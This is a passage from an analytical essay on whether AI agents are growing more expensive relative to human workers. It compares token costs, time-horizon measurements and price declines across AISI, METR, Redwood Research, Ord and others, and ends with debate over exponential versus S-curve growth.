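- Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two separate runs, a rule that excludes most lucky successes.
- Reliability is the share of runs that succeed on the tasks within a model's reach.
- Efficiency is the number of output tokens the model needs to solve those tasks.

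The table gives the estimated change from the oldest to the newest model on each benchmark, for a task of average difficulty.

| Benchmark | Reach (points) | Reliability (points) | Output tokens per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow security tasks | +49 | +22 | −75% |
| TerminalBench | +25 | +15 | −33% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 | +10 | −19% |
| FrontierMath | +63 | +61 | no clear change |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 | +22 | no clear change |
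| HealthBench | +10 | no clear change | −49% |

Reach improved on all six benchmarks, reliability on five and efficiency on four. On FrontierMath, TerminalBench and the security tasks, the gains in reach and reliability were largest on the hardest tasks. Efficiency is harder to compare, because newer models solve harder tasks, which may need more tokens. But the efficiency gains on security and software tasks remained when the researchers counted only tasks that every model could solve.

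Each of these changes lowers the cost per success at constant prices. If a newer model uses a third fewer tokens on a task and succeeds 85% of the time instead of 70%, the cost per success falls by 45%. The drop is larger still on tasks newly within reach, because the older model could hardly solve them at any price. However, these estimates count only output tokens, and input makes up most of an agent's bill. Newer models also did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark, according to AISI.

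### Longer tasks need more tokens

AISI also tested the first premise of the argument from cost, that longer tasks use more tokens. The researchers took 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of their own security tasks and found the cheapest success on each, meaning the fewest tokens any agent had needed. These minimums followed a power law:

tokens ∝ (human task length)^b, with b between roughly 0.7 and 1.0

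A task 40 times as long needs 40 times as many tokens if the exponent is 1, and about 13 times as many if it is 0.7. Either way, the token cost of the cheapest success rises no faster than a person's wage for the same work. Both exponents are also well below 2, the value that re-reading would produce if the number of rounds grew in proportion to task length and the agent never compacted its record.

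AISI gives the example of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long task. These round figures seem to rise more steeply than the fitted exponents would predict. They increase roughly 1,000-fold between a minute and an hour, but even an exponent of 1 would give only a 60-fold increase.

The fit may also be biased in two ways. Agents solve long tasks less often, so the cheapest success on a long task is picked from a smaller sample and may cost more as a result, which would make the estimated exponent too high. Token caps lower the estimate because they exclude the most expensive solutions. More importantly, the power law leaves out the cost of failed attempts.

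*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compares the tokens that models generate per correct answer with the times of the five fastest human solvers on a collection of mathematical programming puzzles. On problems that the models solved fairly reliably, most of the exponents relating tokens to human time were below 1, meaning that token use grew more slowly than human time. For three of the four strongest models, including Claude Opus 4.6, the whole 90% confidence interval was below 1. But success fell steeply on longer problems, dropping to 50% on those that took humans only a few hours. On these puzzles, failures limited the models more than the length of successful solutions did.

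A token cap cuts off the longest tasks first, so it shortens the measured time horizon. AISI estimated horizons on its narrow security tasks at different token budgets, counting a success as a failure if it took more tokens than the budget allowed. For the best recent models, the 80% horizon was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. Among models released over the previous year, the trend in horizons was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

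The 14-hour horizon was still cheap to reach. In AISI's March tests, runs capped at 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Returns diminished, however. Raising the budget 20 times lengthened the horizon only sevenfold, so the tokens allowed per hour of horizon nearly tripled. The March study found a similar pattern in success rates, which rose by about the same number of percentage points with each doubling of the budget. If going from 5 million to 10 million tokens adds five points, the next five points take another 10 million tokens and the five after that another 20 million. A curve like this never flattens when plotted against the logarithm of tokens, but each further point takes more tokens than the last.

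### Larger tasks or more spending on the same task

A rising curve can mean that longer tasks need more tokens, just as they take a person more hours. It can also mean that an agent is using more tokens on the same task by retrying and rechecking. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates these two effects because only the second makes the agent more expensive relative to a person. Redwood expects each model's costs to rise in proportion to task length at first, much as human wages do. Near the limit of the model's ability, each further gain should cost much more. With better models, costs would remain proportional for longer tasks.

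Results for single tasks suggest that the first effect explains much of the rise. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, found that an agent's successes on any one task tend to come within a narrow range of token counts. Below that range the agent nearly always fails, and above it extra tokens add little. Because the range differs from task to task, averaging over many tasks produces a smooth curve. Independent retries would spread successes on a single task over a wider range, because if each attempt has the same small chance of success, going from a 10% to a 90% chance of solving the task takes about 22 times as many attempts.

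This pattern makes it hard to forecast results at large token budgets from tests at small ones. Jorgensen and colleagues could distinguish successive generations of models using just 20 runs cut off at a million tokens. But they could not easily predict which new tasks a new model would solve, and those tasks determine where its curve ends.

The most cost-effective token budget can be well below the point where the success rate levels off. AISI and the security company Irregular calculated the cost per success at different budgets on difficult security tasks. It was high at small budgets because few attempts succeeded, then fell, then rose again as agents spent more on runs that had already gone wrong. A user who can retry or hand the task to a person can therefore often save money by stopping a run even though it might still succeed.

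### Finding a correct answer and recognising it

Extra attempts are most useful when a person or program can tell which one worked. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues showed this in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a study of models that are now old. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer competition mathematics problems repeatedly. At least one answer was correct on 82.9% of problems with 100 attempts per problem, and on 98.4% with 10,000. But when they chose a final answer by majority vote or with a model trained to score answers, the largest gain in accuracy over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

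The attempts included correct answers that the selection methods failed to pick. If a model gets a problem right once in 100 attempts, 300 attempts have a 95% chance of including a correct answer, but a majority vote will still choose the most common wrong answer, even with more attempts. In programming, tests can select the correct answers. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of software bugs, making 250 attempts per bug raised the share that Brown and colleagues' model could fix from 15.9% to 56%.

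Poor selection has the same effect in newer work. *Test-Time Personalization* (2026) uses a scoring model to pick the best of up to 30 pieces of personalised text. In two of 15 combinations of task and scorer, the scores had almost no relation to quality and the curve was nearly flat. A better scorer could have made use of the same samples, so the text generator wasn't necessarily at its limit.

In AISI's main experiment, feedback helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, where agents had no tools. Repeated submissions raised success there by 25 points with feedback and by 9 without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16 points with feedback and 13 without it, and on TerminalBench and FrontierMath, feedback made no statistically significant difference to success. Agents could run code on these three benchmarks, so they could check some of their work themselves.

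Even the results without feedback are somewhat generous, because a run counted as a success if any of its answers was correct. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks, but not on SWE-Bench Pro, where agents that found a correct solution kept it.

The same problem affects comparisons between one long run and many short ones. At the same total budget, ten runs solved 61% of the questions from Humanity's Last Exam at least once, compared with 42% for a single run, though someone would still have to recognise the correct answer among the ten. On HealthBench, success rose from 50% to 78%, but part of that gain may come from scoring errors. The language model that graded the answers was often too generous or too harsh, by similar amounts. Each extra attempt is another chance of an overly generous grade, so these errors don't cancel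 out when one high score out of ten is enough, even if they do on average, as McFadyen and colleagues argue. Errors on Humanity's Last Exam were far too rare to explain the gain there.

Splitting the token budget across several runs often helped less with the newest models. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did better with one long run than with ten short ones. This fits the finding that better models can work productively for longer, so tests that use many short attempts may underestimate their progress.

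### Rebuilding whole programs

Most software benchmarks allow too little spending to show what agents can do on projects that take people weeks. Many stop at about $1 to $10 per task, according to *MirrorCode*, which describes a benchmark that the research groups Epoch AI and METR built to allow much more. An agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. It can run the original, read the documentation and test its own version against examples. A solution counts only if its output exactly matches the original's on every test, including the roughly one third that the agent never sees.

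In one task, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology program with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks, which would cost $8,000 to $68,000 at $100 an hour. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, so the task strictly counts as a failure, but the failed test concerned a detail of a rarely used command. One run on one of the largest programs lasted 19 days and cost $2,600.

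MirrorCode's limits on tokens and time can still create a plateau. The public leaderboard allows 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt, so an agent that needed 19 days would fail however capable it was. The original paper had no time limit but capped most attempts at a billion tokens. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that in June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, solved 56% of the tasks, and that every model failed the most complex ones.

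These projects are unusually well suited to agents because the original program is a complete specification and tests immediately show whether a change works. One commenter on *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argued that such projects could also be divided among a large team of people who each know little about the whole, and expected weaker results on projects that can't be divided this way. Memorisation may also help, since the models had probably seen the original code in training. But Epoch AI found that agents rebuilt several programs that showed no signs of memorisation and failed on some that did, so it is unlikely to explain most of the results. MirrorCode is therefore good evidence that length alone doesn't make a project too expensive, but much weaker evidence about long projects with vague goals.

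### OpenAI's unit-distance result

AI models can be tested on mathematics problems that no person has solved. In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that this maximum grows only slightly faster than n, as n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, the model's construction gives at least n^(1+δ) pairs for some fixed δ above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

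After mathematicians verified the proof, OpenAI measured how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of test-time compute and published the resulting curve. The problem had been open for almost 80 years, but Rybin estimated in *Understanding LLM math capabilities via search* that the solution cost less than $100.

OpenAI drew this curve for a problem it already knew its model could solve, so the curve can't show how often extra computing leads to a solution on an open problem chosen in advance. Rybin estimated that GPT-5.5 Pro has a 0.4% chance of solving a minor open problem in one attempt. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) similarly argue in *FrontierMath Erdős* that nobody can calculate a success rate or a cost per success from announced successes without knowing the number of failures and the money spent.

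Their benchmark supplies both for 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. Bloom, who runs a website that collects Erdős's problems, chose them for their difficulty and mathematical interest. An agent could spend up to $300 and 72 hours on each, and had to write its proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 (3%), and the other four models solved none. Astra's cost per solved problem was at most about $10,200, counting failed attempts. The agents may also have found valid arguments that they failed to formalise in Lean. Each model made one attempt per problem at a single budget, so the results don't show whether Astra could have solved any of the other 66 with a larger budget.

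## Cost data: are agents getting dearer relative to people?

Agents use far more tokens per task than they did a few years ago, but they also do much longer tasks, which cost more when people do them too. To account for both changes, we can divide the agent's cost for a task by a person's. If the longest tasks agents can do triple in both length and cost each year, this cost ratio stays the same. If their cost grows fivefold instead, the ratio rises by two thirds a year, and the affordability ceiling falls behind what agents could do regardless of cost.

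Ord and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, both used METR's data to find out which of these is happening. Ord found moderate evidence that the best agents are becoming more expensive relative to people. Redwood put the ratio of agent cost to human cost at about 3%, with no upward trend. Much of the disagreement comes from what each counted as the cost of a task.

### Ord's hourly cost

By Ord's figures, the number of parameters in leading models grew about 4,000-fold in the seven years to late 2025, and the number of tokens generated per task grew about 100,000-fold. Models also became much more efficient, so we can't tell from these figures how the cost of a task changed. To measure this, Ord defined an agent's hourly cost as the cost of a task at its 50% time horizon divided by the hours a person would need for that task. An agent that costs $10 to run on a task that takes a person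 two hours has an hourly cost of $5, even if it finishes in 20 minutes.

Ord used a chart from METR's evaluation of GPT-5 that shows how each agent's 50% horizon grows with the amount spent per task. To draw the curves, METR counted a run as a failure at any spending level where it hadn't yet finished. METR's total spending on each model was unsuitable because METR runs its agents until more tokens stop helping, and sometimes far beyond that point, so the total can include a lot of spending that achieved nothing.

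Both axes of the chart are logarithmic, so every fixed hourly cost is a straight line with a slope of 1. The curve for people is close to such a line, because an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as a one-hour task. The agents' curves rise steeply at first and then flatten. For each agent, Ord drew the line of constant hourly cost that just touches its curve. He called the point of contact, where the agent's hourly cost is lowest, the sweet spot.

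Suppose an agent has a horizon of six minutes when it can spend $1 per task, one hour at $4 and two hours at $40. Its hourly costs are $10, $4 and $20, so the sweet spot is near the one-hour horizon. The horizon grows faster than the spending up to that point and more slowly after it. Diminishing returns set in a little before the sweet spot, because by then the return on the last dollar has already fallen to the average return on all the dollars before it. Ord, speaking more loosely, describes the sweet spot itself as the point where they set in.

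Ord also marks where each plateau begins. His "saturation point" is where the slope has fallen to a tenth of its value at the sweet spot. There, spending 10% more lengthens the horizon by only about 1%. If the slope stayed the same from then on, doubling the horizon would take about 1,000 times as much money (2^10). Ord acknowledges that the one-tenth threshold is arbitrary.

The table shows some of the hourly costs he read from the chart. A software engineer cost at best $120 an hour.

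| Agent | At a cheaper point on its curve | Near its limit |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 (sweet spot) | $13 (start of the plateau) |
| GPT-5 | $13 (45-minute tasks) | $120 (two-hour tasks) |
| o3 | $40 (sweet spot) | $350 (its full horizon of 1.5 hours) |

These figures imply that GPT-5 needs a budget of about $10 per task for a 45-minute horizon and $240 for a two-hour horizon, so making the horizon 2.7 times as long takes about 25 times the budget. At its full horizon, o3 cost almost three times as much as the engineer and still failed half the time.

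When Ord compared the agents, those with longer time horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, both at their sweet spots and at their saturation points. He found what he called moderate evidence that the cost of reaching the time horizons is growing exponentially, that the hourly cost is too, and that some models' hourly cost is now close to a person's. If so, part of METR's trend comes from increases in spending that can't continue, and practical uses of agents will fall further behind the trend.

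### How strong is the chart's evidence?

The weakest part of the data is the price of OpenAI's models. METR estimated the costs of o3 and GPT-5 from the cost of o1, an older and particularly expensive model, rather than using their actual prices. Ord was puzzled that OpenAI's reasoning models looked so much more expensive than those from Anthropic and xAI, and he warned that their true costs might be several times lower. If they were five times lower, o3's hourly cost at its full horizon would drop from $350 to $70, and GPT-5's on two-hour tasks from $120 to $24. Both would then be well below the engineer's $120. Because these models had both long horizons and high estimated costs, the correction would also weaken the link between horizon and cost.

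Ord compared cost with time horizon and listed a plot of cost against release date as future work. His chart had few models, and he fitted no trend lines. Newer models did not always cost more. Grok 4's sweet-spot cost was about 40 cents an hour, the same as that of the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

In an appendix, Ord looked at a similar chart that covers more models and counts tokens instead of dollars, which avoids the price estimates. Models with longer horizons still tended to use more tokens. The gap between OpenAI's reasoning models and the rest was smaller, which supports his suspicion about the prices. However, the chart comes from METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which warns that comparing absolute token use between models can be misleading because they ran with different scaffolds and interfaces. For example, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's interface couldn't return several candidate outputs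 for one request, so the scaffold used more tokens per action, and METR raised the budget to 32 million tokens per attempt. Performance improved only modestly beyond 5 million tokens.

METR also hadn't tried to keep costs low. Rein told Filan that in many of its scaffolds the model proposes several actions, reviews them and picks the best. A user might get nearly the same result for less money with a simpler scaffold. Data from such runs can therefore overstate the cost of an ability, and if METR's scaffolds became more elaborate over time, the data could also show a rise in costs that users could have avoided.

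By February 2026, Ord was describing his evidence more cautiously. He told a reader in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026) that the limited METR data had given him only "weak evidence of a noisy trend".

### Bigger tasks or a bigger share of the human price

Agents can become more expensive to run without becoming less competitive with people. In the Redwood Research post described in the previous section, Ryan Greenblatt distinguishes spending more because tasks are larger from spending more on the same task. To tell them apart, he measures an agent's cost as a share of what a person would cost for the same work.

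Suppose a person costs $120 an hour and an agent can do one-hour tasks for $4, or 3.3% of the person's price. A new model does four-hour tasks, which would cost $480 from a person, for $16. The agent's price is still 3.3% of the person's, and developers could repeat the same improvement many times without making agents uncompetitive. If the new model needs $160 for the four-hour task, the share rises to 33%. Another tenfold rise would make the agent more expensive than the person, so this kind of progress could not continue for long.

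Greenblatt suspected that most progress in 2025 was repeatable. He thought a likely exception was AI models' gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where some of the key advances probably let models make good use of much more computing relative to human cost. His graphs used invented data, so the post clarified the question but didn't answer it.

Ord replied in the comments on Redwood Research's post, as reproduced from the Effective Altruism Forum. He agreed that some kinds of rising cost were probably harmless and others a problem, but he doubted that Greenblatt had found the right way to separate them. Greenblatt expected agents' costs to grow in proportion to task length at first, as people's do. Ord pointed out that at low budgets, METR's curves show horizons growing much faster than spending, in some cases as roughly its fifth power. This strengthened the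 case for treating the early part of each curve separately. He also noted that newer models weren't always better value. The curves for OpenAI's models crossed, so which model was cheapest depended on the length of the task. Even where a newer model was better at every budget, its sweet spot could have a higher hourly cost.

Greenblatt answered, and Ord conceded, that METR's curves don't show the best result an agent can achieve with each budget, because METR made them by cutting off runs that had much larger budgets. An agent with a $100 budget may explore and test for a long time before it submits anything. If METR cuts it off at $10, it scores zero, although it might have solved the task for $10 if it had been given that limit. GPT-5 tended to submit late, and the curves of several models jump near the end, where a reminder prompted them to submit their work.

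METR makes the same distinction in its survey of ability metrics. Cutting runs off early probably makes agents look too expensive at small budgets. It could also explain some of the steepness Ord noticed, since an agent that submits late seems to gain a lot from its last few dollars. METR's later metric, the expenditure horizon, compares agents and people at equal spending.

### Redwood's reanalysis

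In 2026 Redwood Research followed Greenblatt's argument with a more detailed study of METR's public data, using individual runs instead of the chart. It estimated each run's cost from the number of tokens and divided that by the cost of having a person do the task.

The study calculated the cost ratio at each model's 50% horizon from the model's successful runs on tasks 0.79 to 1.29 times that length. The median cost for recent frontier models was roughly 3% of the human cost, or about $3.60 per hour of human work if the person costs $120 an hour. The ratio did not trend upward as horizons grew from minutes to hours, and widening or narrowing the range of task lengths didn't change this.

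The study also asked how quickly the horizon would have grown if users had refused to pay more than a small fraction of the human price. It fitted one curve for the chance that an agent solves a task of length t, and another for the chance that a solution costs less than the cap:

P(solved within the cap) = P(solved) × P(cost below the cap, if solved)

The affordable horizon is the longest task for which this product is at least 50%. The doubling time was between 3.0 and 3.3 months without a cap and with caps at a quarter, an eighth and a thirty-second of the human cost, which means growth of about 12- to 16-fold in a year. At $120 an hour, the strictest cap allows only $3.75 for each hour of human work, so rising spending can hardly have driven the trend. However, the strict caps excluded some models, so the trend at those caps describes only the rest.

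### Why the two methods disagree

GPT-5 illustrates the disagreement. In Redwood's data, its successful runs on tasks of one to two hours cost a median of $1.29. By Ord's method, it needs a budget of more than $10 per task to reach a 50% horizon in the same range.

The difference arises because METR calculates the horizon from a curve fitted to tasks of all lengths. Suppose each of an agent's successes costs $4 for every hour the task would take a human. The agent's 50% horizon is two hours, but it also solves a few eight-hour tasks. A success costs $8 on a two-hour task and $32 on an eight-hour task. If METR cut every run off at $8, the successes on eight-hour tasks would become failures, and the fitted horizon would drop below two hours. Restoring the two-hour horizon takes a budget of $32 per run. Dividing that by two hours gives an hourly cost of $16, four times the actual hourly cost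 of the agent's successes.

In the real data, spending above $10 lengthened GPT-5's horizon mostly through expensive successes on tasks of four to 16 hours. Redwood calculated that Ord's method overstated the typical hourly cost of a success near the horizon by a factor of 9 to 64, depending on the model. Because that factor varies so much, a trend in Ord's figures could reflect which long tasks each model happened to solve.

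A change in METR's tasks accounts for a smaller part of the gap. Ord's chart used the original set of tasks, while Redwood used the newer one, which raised the estimate of GPT-5's horizon by 55%, according to METR (2026). For the same spending, a 55% longer horizon lowers the hourly cost by about a third, far too little to explain a ninefold difference.

Ord's figure is a poor estimate of what a typical success costs, but it is still useful for setting a single spending limit for tasks of every length, because it shows how high the limit must be to get the agent's full measured performance. Redwood's study is the stronger evidence on whether agents have become more expensive relative to people on METR's tasks. It covers more models and newer ones, counts what the agents spent on each task, and doesn't price o3 and GPT-5 as if they were o1.

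### Testing the 3% figure

Redwood's estimate also has weaknesses. One is that it uses only successful runs, and at any given length agents may solve mainly the tasks that are cheap for them. Suppose that, of ten eight-hour tasks, three need $20 of tokens, three need $200 and four need $2,000. If the agent solves only the three cheapest, the median cost of a success is $20, however expensive the other seven would be. Redwood found that the cost ratio among successes fell as tasks got longer, and attributed this to the same selection effect.

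Two checks reduce the concern. The ratio also stayed well below 1 at the 80% horizon, where agents solve most tasks and selection matters less, although o1-preview and o1 were noticeably more expensive there. Including failed runs raised the median for o1-preview, o1 and o3, which spent heavily even when they failed, but made little difference for most other models. AISI's study of the cheapest successes, described in the previous section, also found that token use grew no faster than human task length. But it also included only successful runs, so it can't settle this question.

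METR's data include only the total number of tokens in each run, so Redwood estimated the cost by multiplying that total by the average of the model's input and output prices on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many models. This could have badly overestimated the cost of runs in which most tokens were cheap cached input. Any underestimate would be much smaller, because output is the most expensive kind of token and the average of the two prices is always more than half the output price. Even if every token had been output, the true cost at those prices would have been less than double the estimate, or under 6% of the human cost. This limit is less certain for a few models, for which Redwood had to use the price of a closely related model.

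Estimates of what people cost may be a larger source of error. METR says its human times are probably too long, because the people it hired were new to the work. In METR's small comparison, maintainers were 5 to 18 times as fast as outside contractors. If that holds generally, an agent that costs 3% as much as a contractor would cost 15% to 54% as much as a maintainer on the same wage.

Failures and human checking also raise the price of a usable result. At the 50% horizon, each success comes with one failure on average. The table adjusts the 3% estimate for failures and checking, using costs invented for illustration.

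| What the calculation includes | Cost ratio |
|---|---|
| One successful attempt | 3% |
| One success and one failure that cost the same | 6% |
| One success and one failure that cost five times as much | 18% |
| One success and one equally costly failure, compared with a maintainer | 30% to 108% |
| One success and one equally costly failure, with a person spending a fifth of the task's length checking each | 46% |

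Most of these results are below 100%, meaning the agent is still cheaper than a person. But the margin is much narrower than it would be at 3%. In the last row, checking accounts for 40 of the 46 percentage points, and cheaper tokens would not reduce that share.

None of these adjustments creates an upward trend on its own. The ratio would rise as agents improve only if failures became more expensive relative to successes, or if checking took up a growing share of the task. METR's data provide little evidence about either, because programs score the results. The data also provide little evidence about long projects, because the horizon measurements become unreliable above 16 hours.

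### What a larger budget could buy

If agents cost only a few percent of what a person costs, users can afford to spend more on them. How much they would gain depends on how fast returns diminish. For tasks that are easy to check, Greenblatt gives the example of a range in which eight times the computing doubles the time horizon. Each doubling would then multiply the ratio of agent cost to human cost by four, because the human cost also doubles. Starting from 3%, the ratio would be 12% after one doubling, 48% after two and 192% after three. The user could therefore make the horizon four times as long and still pay less than for a person.

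*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives a far more optimistic estimate for software tasks whose results are easy to check. It tentatively puts the 50% horizon of public models in March 2026 between a month and several years, given a budget, including the cost of experiments, equal to what a person would charge. The estimate is based on demonstrations such as a C compiler that Claude wrote almost entirely by itself. It assumes well-designed scaffolds, and the post predicts a much shorter horizon at 90% reliability. Because the budget equals the human price, the figure is in effect an estimate of the affordability ceiling for a favourable kind of work.

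Longer tasks could also be worth more than the wages they replace. In the discussion with Tremlett and Ord, Ben West, who co-led METR's original study of time horizons, pointed out that METR's chart implicitly treats a task twice as long as worth exactly twice as much. He asked about OpenAI data in which computing and revenue had both tripled each year, which OpenAI presented as a sign that more computing leads to more revenue. Ord accepted the numbers but thought it more likely that revenue had determined how much computing the company could afford. These figures show that customers are paying more in total, but not whether an hour of an agent's work has become better value.

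### How quickly a high first price falls

An ability that costs more than a person when it first appears may get cheaper. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured how the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score changed between April 2024 and November 2025. They combined archived token prices with records of how many tokens each model used, so a newer model that was cheaper per token but wrote much more text didn't automatically count as cheaper.

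| Benchmark | Yearly fall in the price of a given score | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 |

These estimates use only models that offered a better score or a lower price than earlier ones. The estimate for the software benchmark, which is the closest to agent work, uses 13 data points and is consistent with no fall in price. Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a threefold fall per year to better algorithms and the rest to cheaper hardware and stronger competition. Prices fell about 31-fold a year in the highest range of GPQA-Diamond scores and 1.7-fold in the lowest.

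At the same time, the cost of running the best available model on these benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year. This can happen while prices fall because the best model keeps changing. If prices fall tenfold but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much computing, the record score costs ten times as much.

This rise is the strongest support for Ord's concern outside METR's data. A benchmark's questions stay the same, so longer tasks can't explain the extra cost, although some of it may come from solving questions that earlier models couldn't solve at any price. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles designed to be easy for people.

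The contribution of this spending to progress varied by benchmark. After adjusting for cost, Gundlach and colleagues found that scores on GPQA-Diamond improved about half as fast. The best models improved only 12% faster than the cost-adjusted trend on SWE-bench Verified and 14% faster on AIME. The SWE-bench result fits Redwood's finding that higher spending explains little of the growth in time horizons, but the sample is again very small.

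Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to another of Ord's essays, also estimates that costs fall very roughly five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve 27% of FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2 has a higher price per token, so the cost fell about threefold, which corresponds to a fivefold fall over a full year. Developers lower the price by training small models to imitate large ones, shortening their reasoning and running them on better chips.

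Epoch AI gives reasons the decline might slow. Models below a certain size probably can't be good general agents, however well developers train them. Small models trained to imitate larger ones also tend to be brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so the price of a benchmark score may be falling faster than the price of useful work.

### From a high price to a delay

If the price of a fixed ability falls f-fold each year, the time until it reaches an affordable level is

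delay in years = ln(first price / affordable price) / ln(f)

Suppose a person charges $15,000 for a month-long project, and an agent's first successful attempts cost $50,000 each. If every attempt succeeds and needs no checking, the agent becomes competitive once an attempt costs $15,000. If half the attempts fail and paying a person to check each one costs $3,000, a success takes two attempts and two checks on average, so an attempt can cost at most $4,500.

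| Yearly fall in price | Delay if every attempt succeeds | Delay with failures and checking |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 6 months | 13 months |
| Fivefold | 9 months | 18 months |
| Twofold | 21 months | 3.5 years |

Failures and checking roughly double the delay in this example, and a slow decline in prices more than doubles it again. The calculation assumes that the success rate and the cost of checking stay constant, but better models would succeed more often and so shorten the delay. If checking alone cost more than the person, no fall in token prices would make the agent cheaper.

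Ord predicts that practical uses will fall further and further behind the frontier. For that to happen, each new ability must take longer than the last to become affordable. This delay grows if the price of new abilities, when they first appear, is a growing multiple of the human price. Suppose this multiple triples each year, while the price of any fixed ability falls to a fifth. The delay then grows by ln(3)/ln(5), or about 0.68 years, for each year of progress at the frontier. Abilities that first appear a year apart become affordable about 1.68 years apart, so affordable capability advances at about 60% of the frontier's pace. If prices only halved each year, it would advance at about 39%.

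Under these assumptions, affordable capability keeps improving, but more slowly than the best results suggest. If the multiple stays constant, as Redwood found for METR's tasks, affordable capability advances at the same pace as the frontier. In a discussion with Tremlett, Ord expected some slowdown in 2026, though not necessarily much, and an appreciable one in 2027 or later. He thought METR's horizons might keep rising in 2026, partly through higher spending, because a benchmark that ignores cost might not show much of the problem.

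## Trends over time: exponential growth or an S-curve

In a frontier plateau, the best models would improve more slowly from one release to the next. METR's time horizons are the longest record of their progress on agent tasks, and so far growth has sped up. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5*, estimated that the 50% horizon had historically doubled about every 210 days, but every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. By November 2026 the doubling time was about 110 days. At that rate the horizon becomes ten times as long in a year, compared with 3.3 times at the historical rate of 210 days.

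Growth this fast has to slow eventually, so the horizons might be following an S-curve, which rises steeply and then levels off. Some researchers argued in early 2026 that the bend was already visible in METR's data.

### Why the early part of an S-curve looks exponential

The usual formula for an S-curve, also called a sigmoid or logistic curve, is

h = L / (1 + e^(−k(d − d0)))

Here h is the time horizon, d is the release date, L is the ceiling and k sets the speed of growth. The date d0 is the inflection point, where the curve begins to flatten and the horizon is half the ceiling.

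Long before d0, the exponential term in the denominator is far larger than 1, so the formula is almost the same as

h ≈ L × e^(k(d − d0))

The early part of an S-curve is nearly identical to exponential growth. Raising the ceiling tenfold and moving the inflection point 3.3 doublings later leaves that early part almost unchanged. Early data can therefore show how fast agents' task horizon is growing, but not where it will level off.

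The table compares an exponential with two S-curves that have the same early growth. The exponential starts at one hour and doubles every four months.

| Months | Exponential | S-curve with a 1,000-hour ceiling | S-curve with a 50-hour ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 8 | 4 hours | 4 hours | 3.7 hours |
| 16 | 16 hours | 15.7 hours | 12 hours |
| 24 | 64 hours | 60 hours | 28 hours |
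| 32 | 256 hours | 204 hours | 42 hours |

After 16 months, the lowest curve is a quarter below the exponential, a smaller gap than the uncertainty in METR's recent estimates. The two ceilings differ 20-fold, but the measurements up to that point could fit either. METR gives this as a reason for not using a logistic trend. If the data cover only the left side of the curve, small changes in the data can greatly change the estimated ceiling.

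### An S-curve fitted to METR's horizons

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR had dismissed the S-curve too quickly. METR had said in its original paper that a fitted sigmoid would have its inflection point far in the future, but gave few details. Ge and colleagues fitted a sigmoid to the 15 models that METR had labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Its inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before their preprint.

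That date implies a low ceiling for agents, of roughly three to four and a half hours. The ceiling would be twice the best horizon in June 2025, which was somewhere between the 1.5 hours of o3, released in April, and the two hours and 17 minutes of GPT-5, released in August.

Much of the difference from METR's result comes from how the curve was fitted. METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon, so predicting twice the true value counts as the same error for a weak model as for a strong one. Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in the horizon itself. Missing GPT-5's horizon by 10% is then an error of about 14 minutes, or 188 when squared, while predicting zero for GPT-4, whose horizon was about four minutes, adds only 16. The fit therefore depends almost entirely on the newest models, and the first five years of data have little effect on it.

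The newest models spanned little more than a year, a period short enough that their horizons, plotted in hours, rose in nearly a straight line. The middle of a sigmoid is also nearly straight, so the fit placed the inflection point in that period. Logarithms are better for testing whether growth is exponential, because exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in each period. The uncertainty in a horizon is also roughly proportional to its length, which is another reason to use logarithms, since they measure errors as ratios.

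Any claim about the shape of progress depends on the choice of scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that no existing measure of AI capability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement. A degree of temperature, by contrast, is the same difference anywhere on the scale. Without such units, the same models can seem to improve exponentially on one measure and plateau on another.

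### Separate curves for base models and reasoning

Ge and colleagues also proposed a model with a reason for the plateau built in. It treats an agent's horizon as the product of two technologies:

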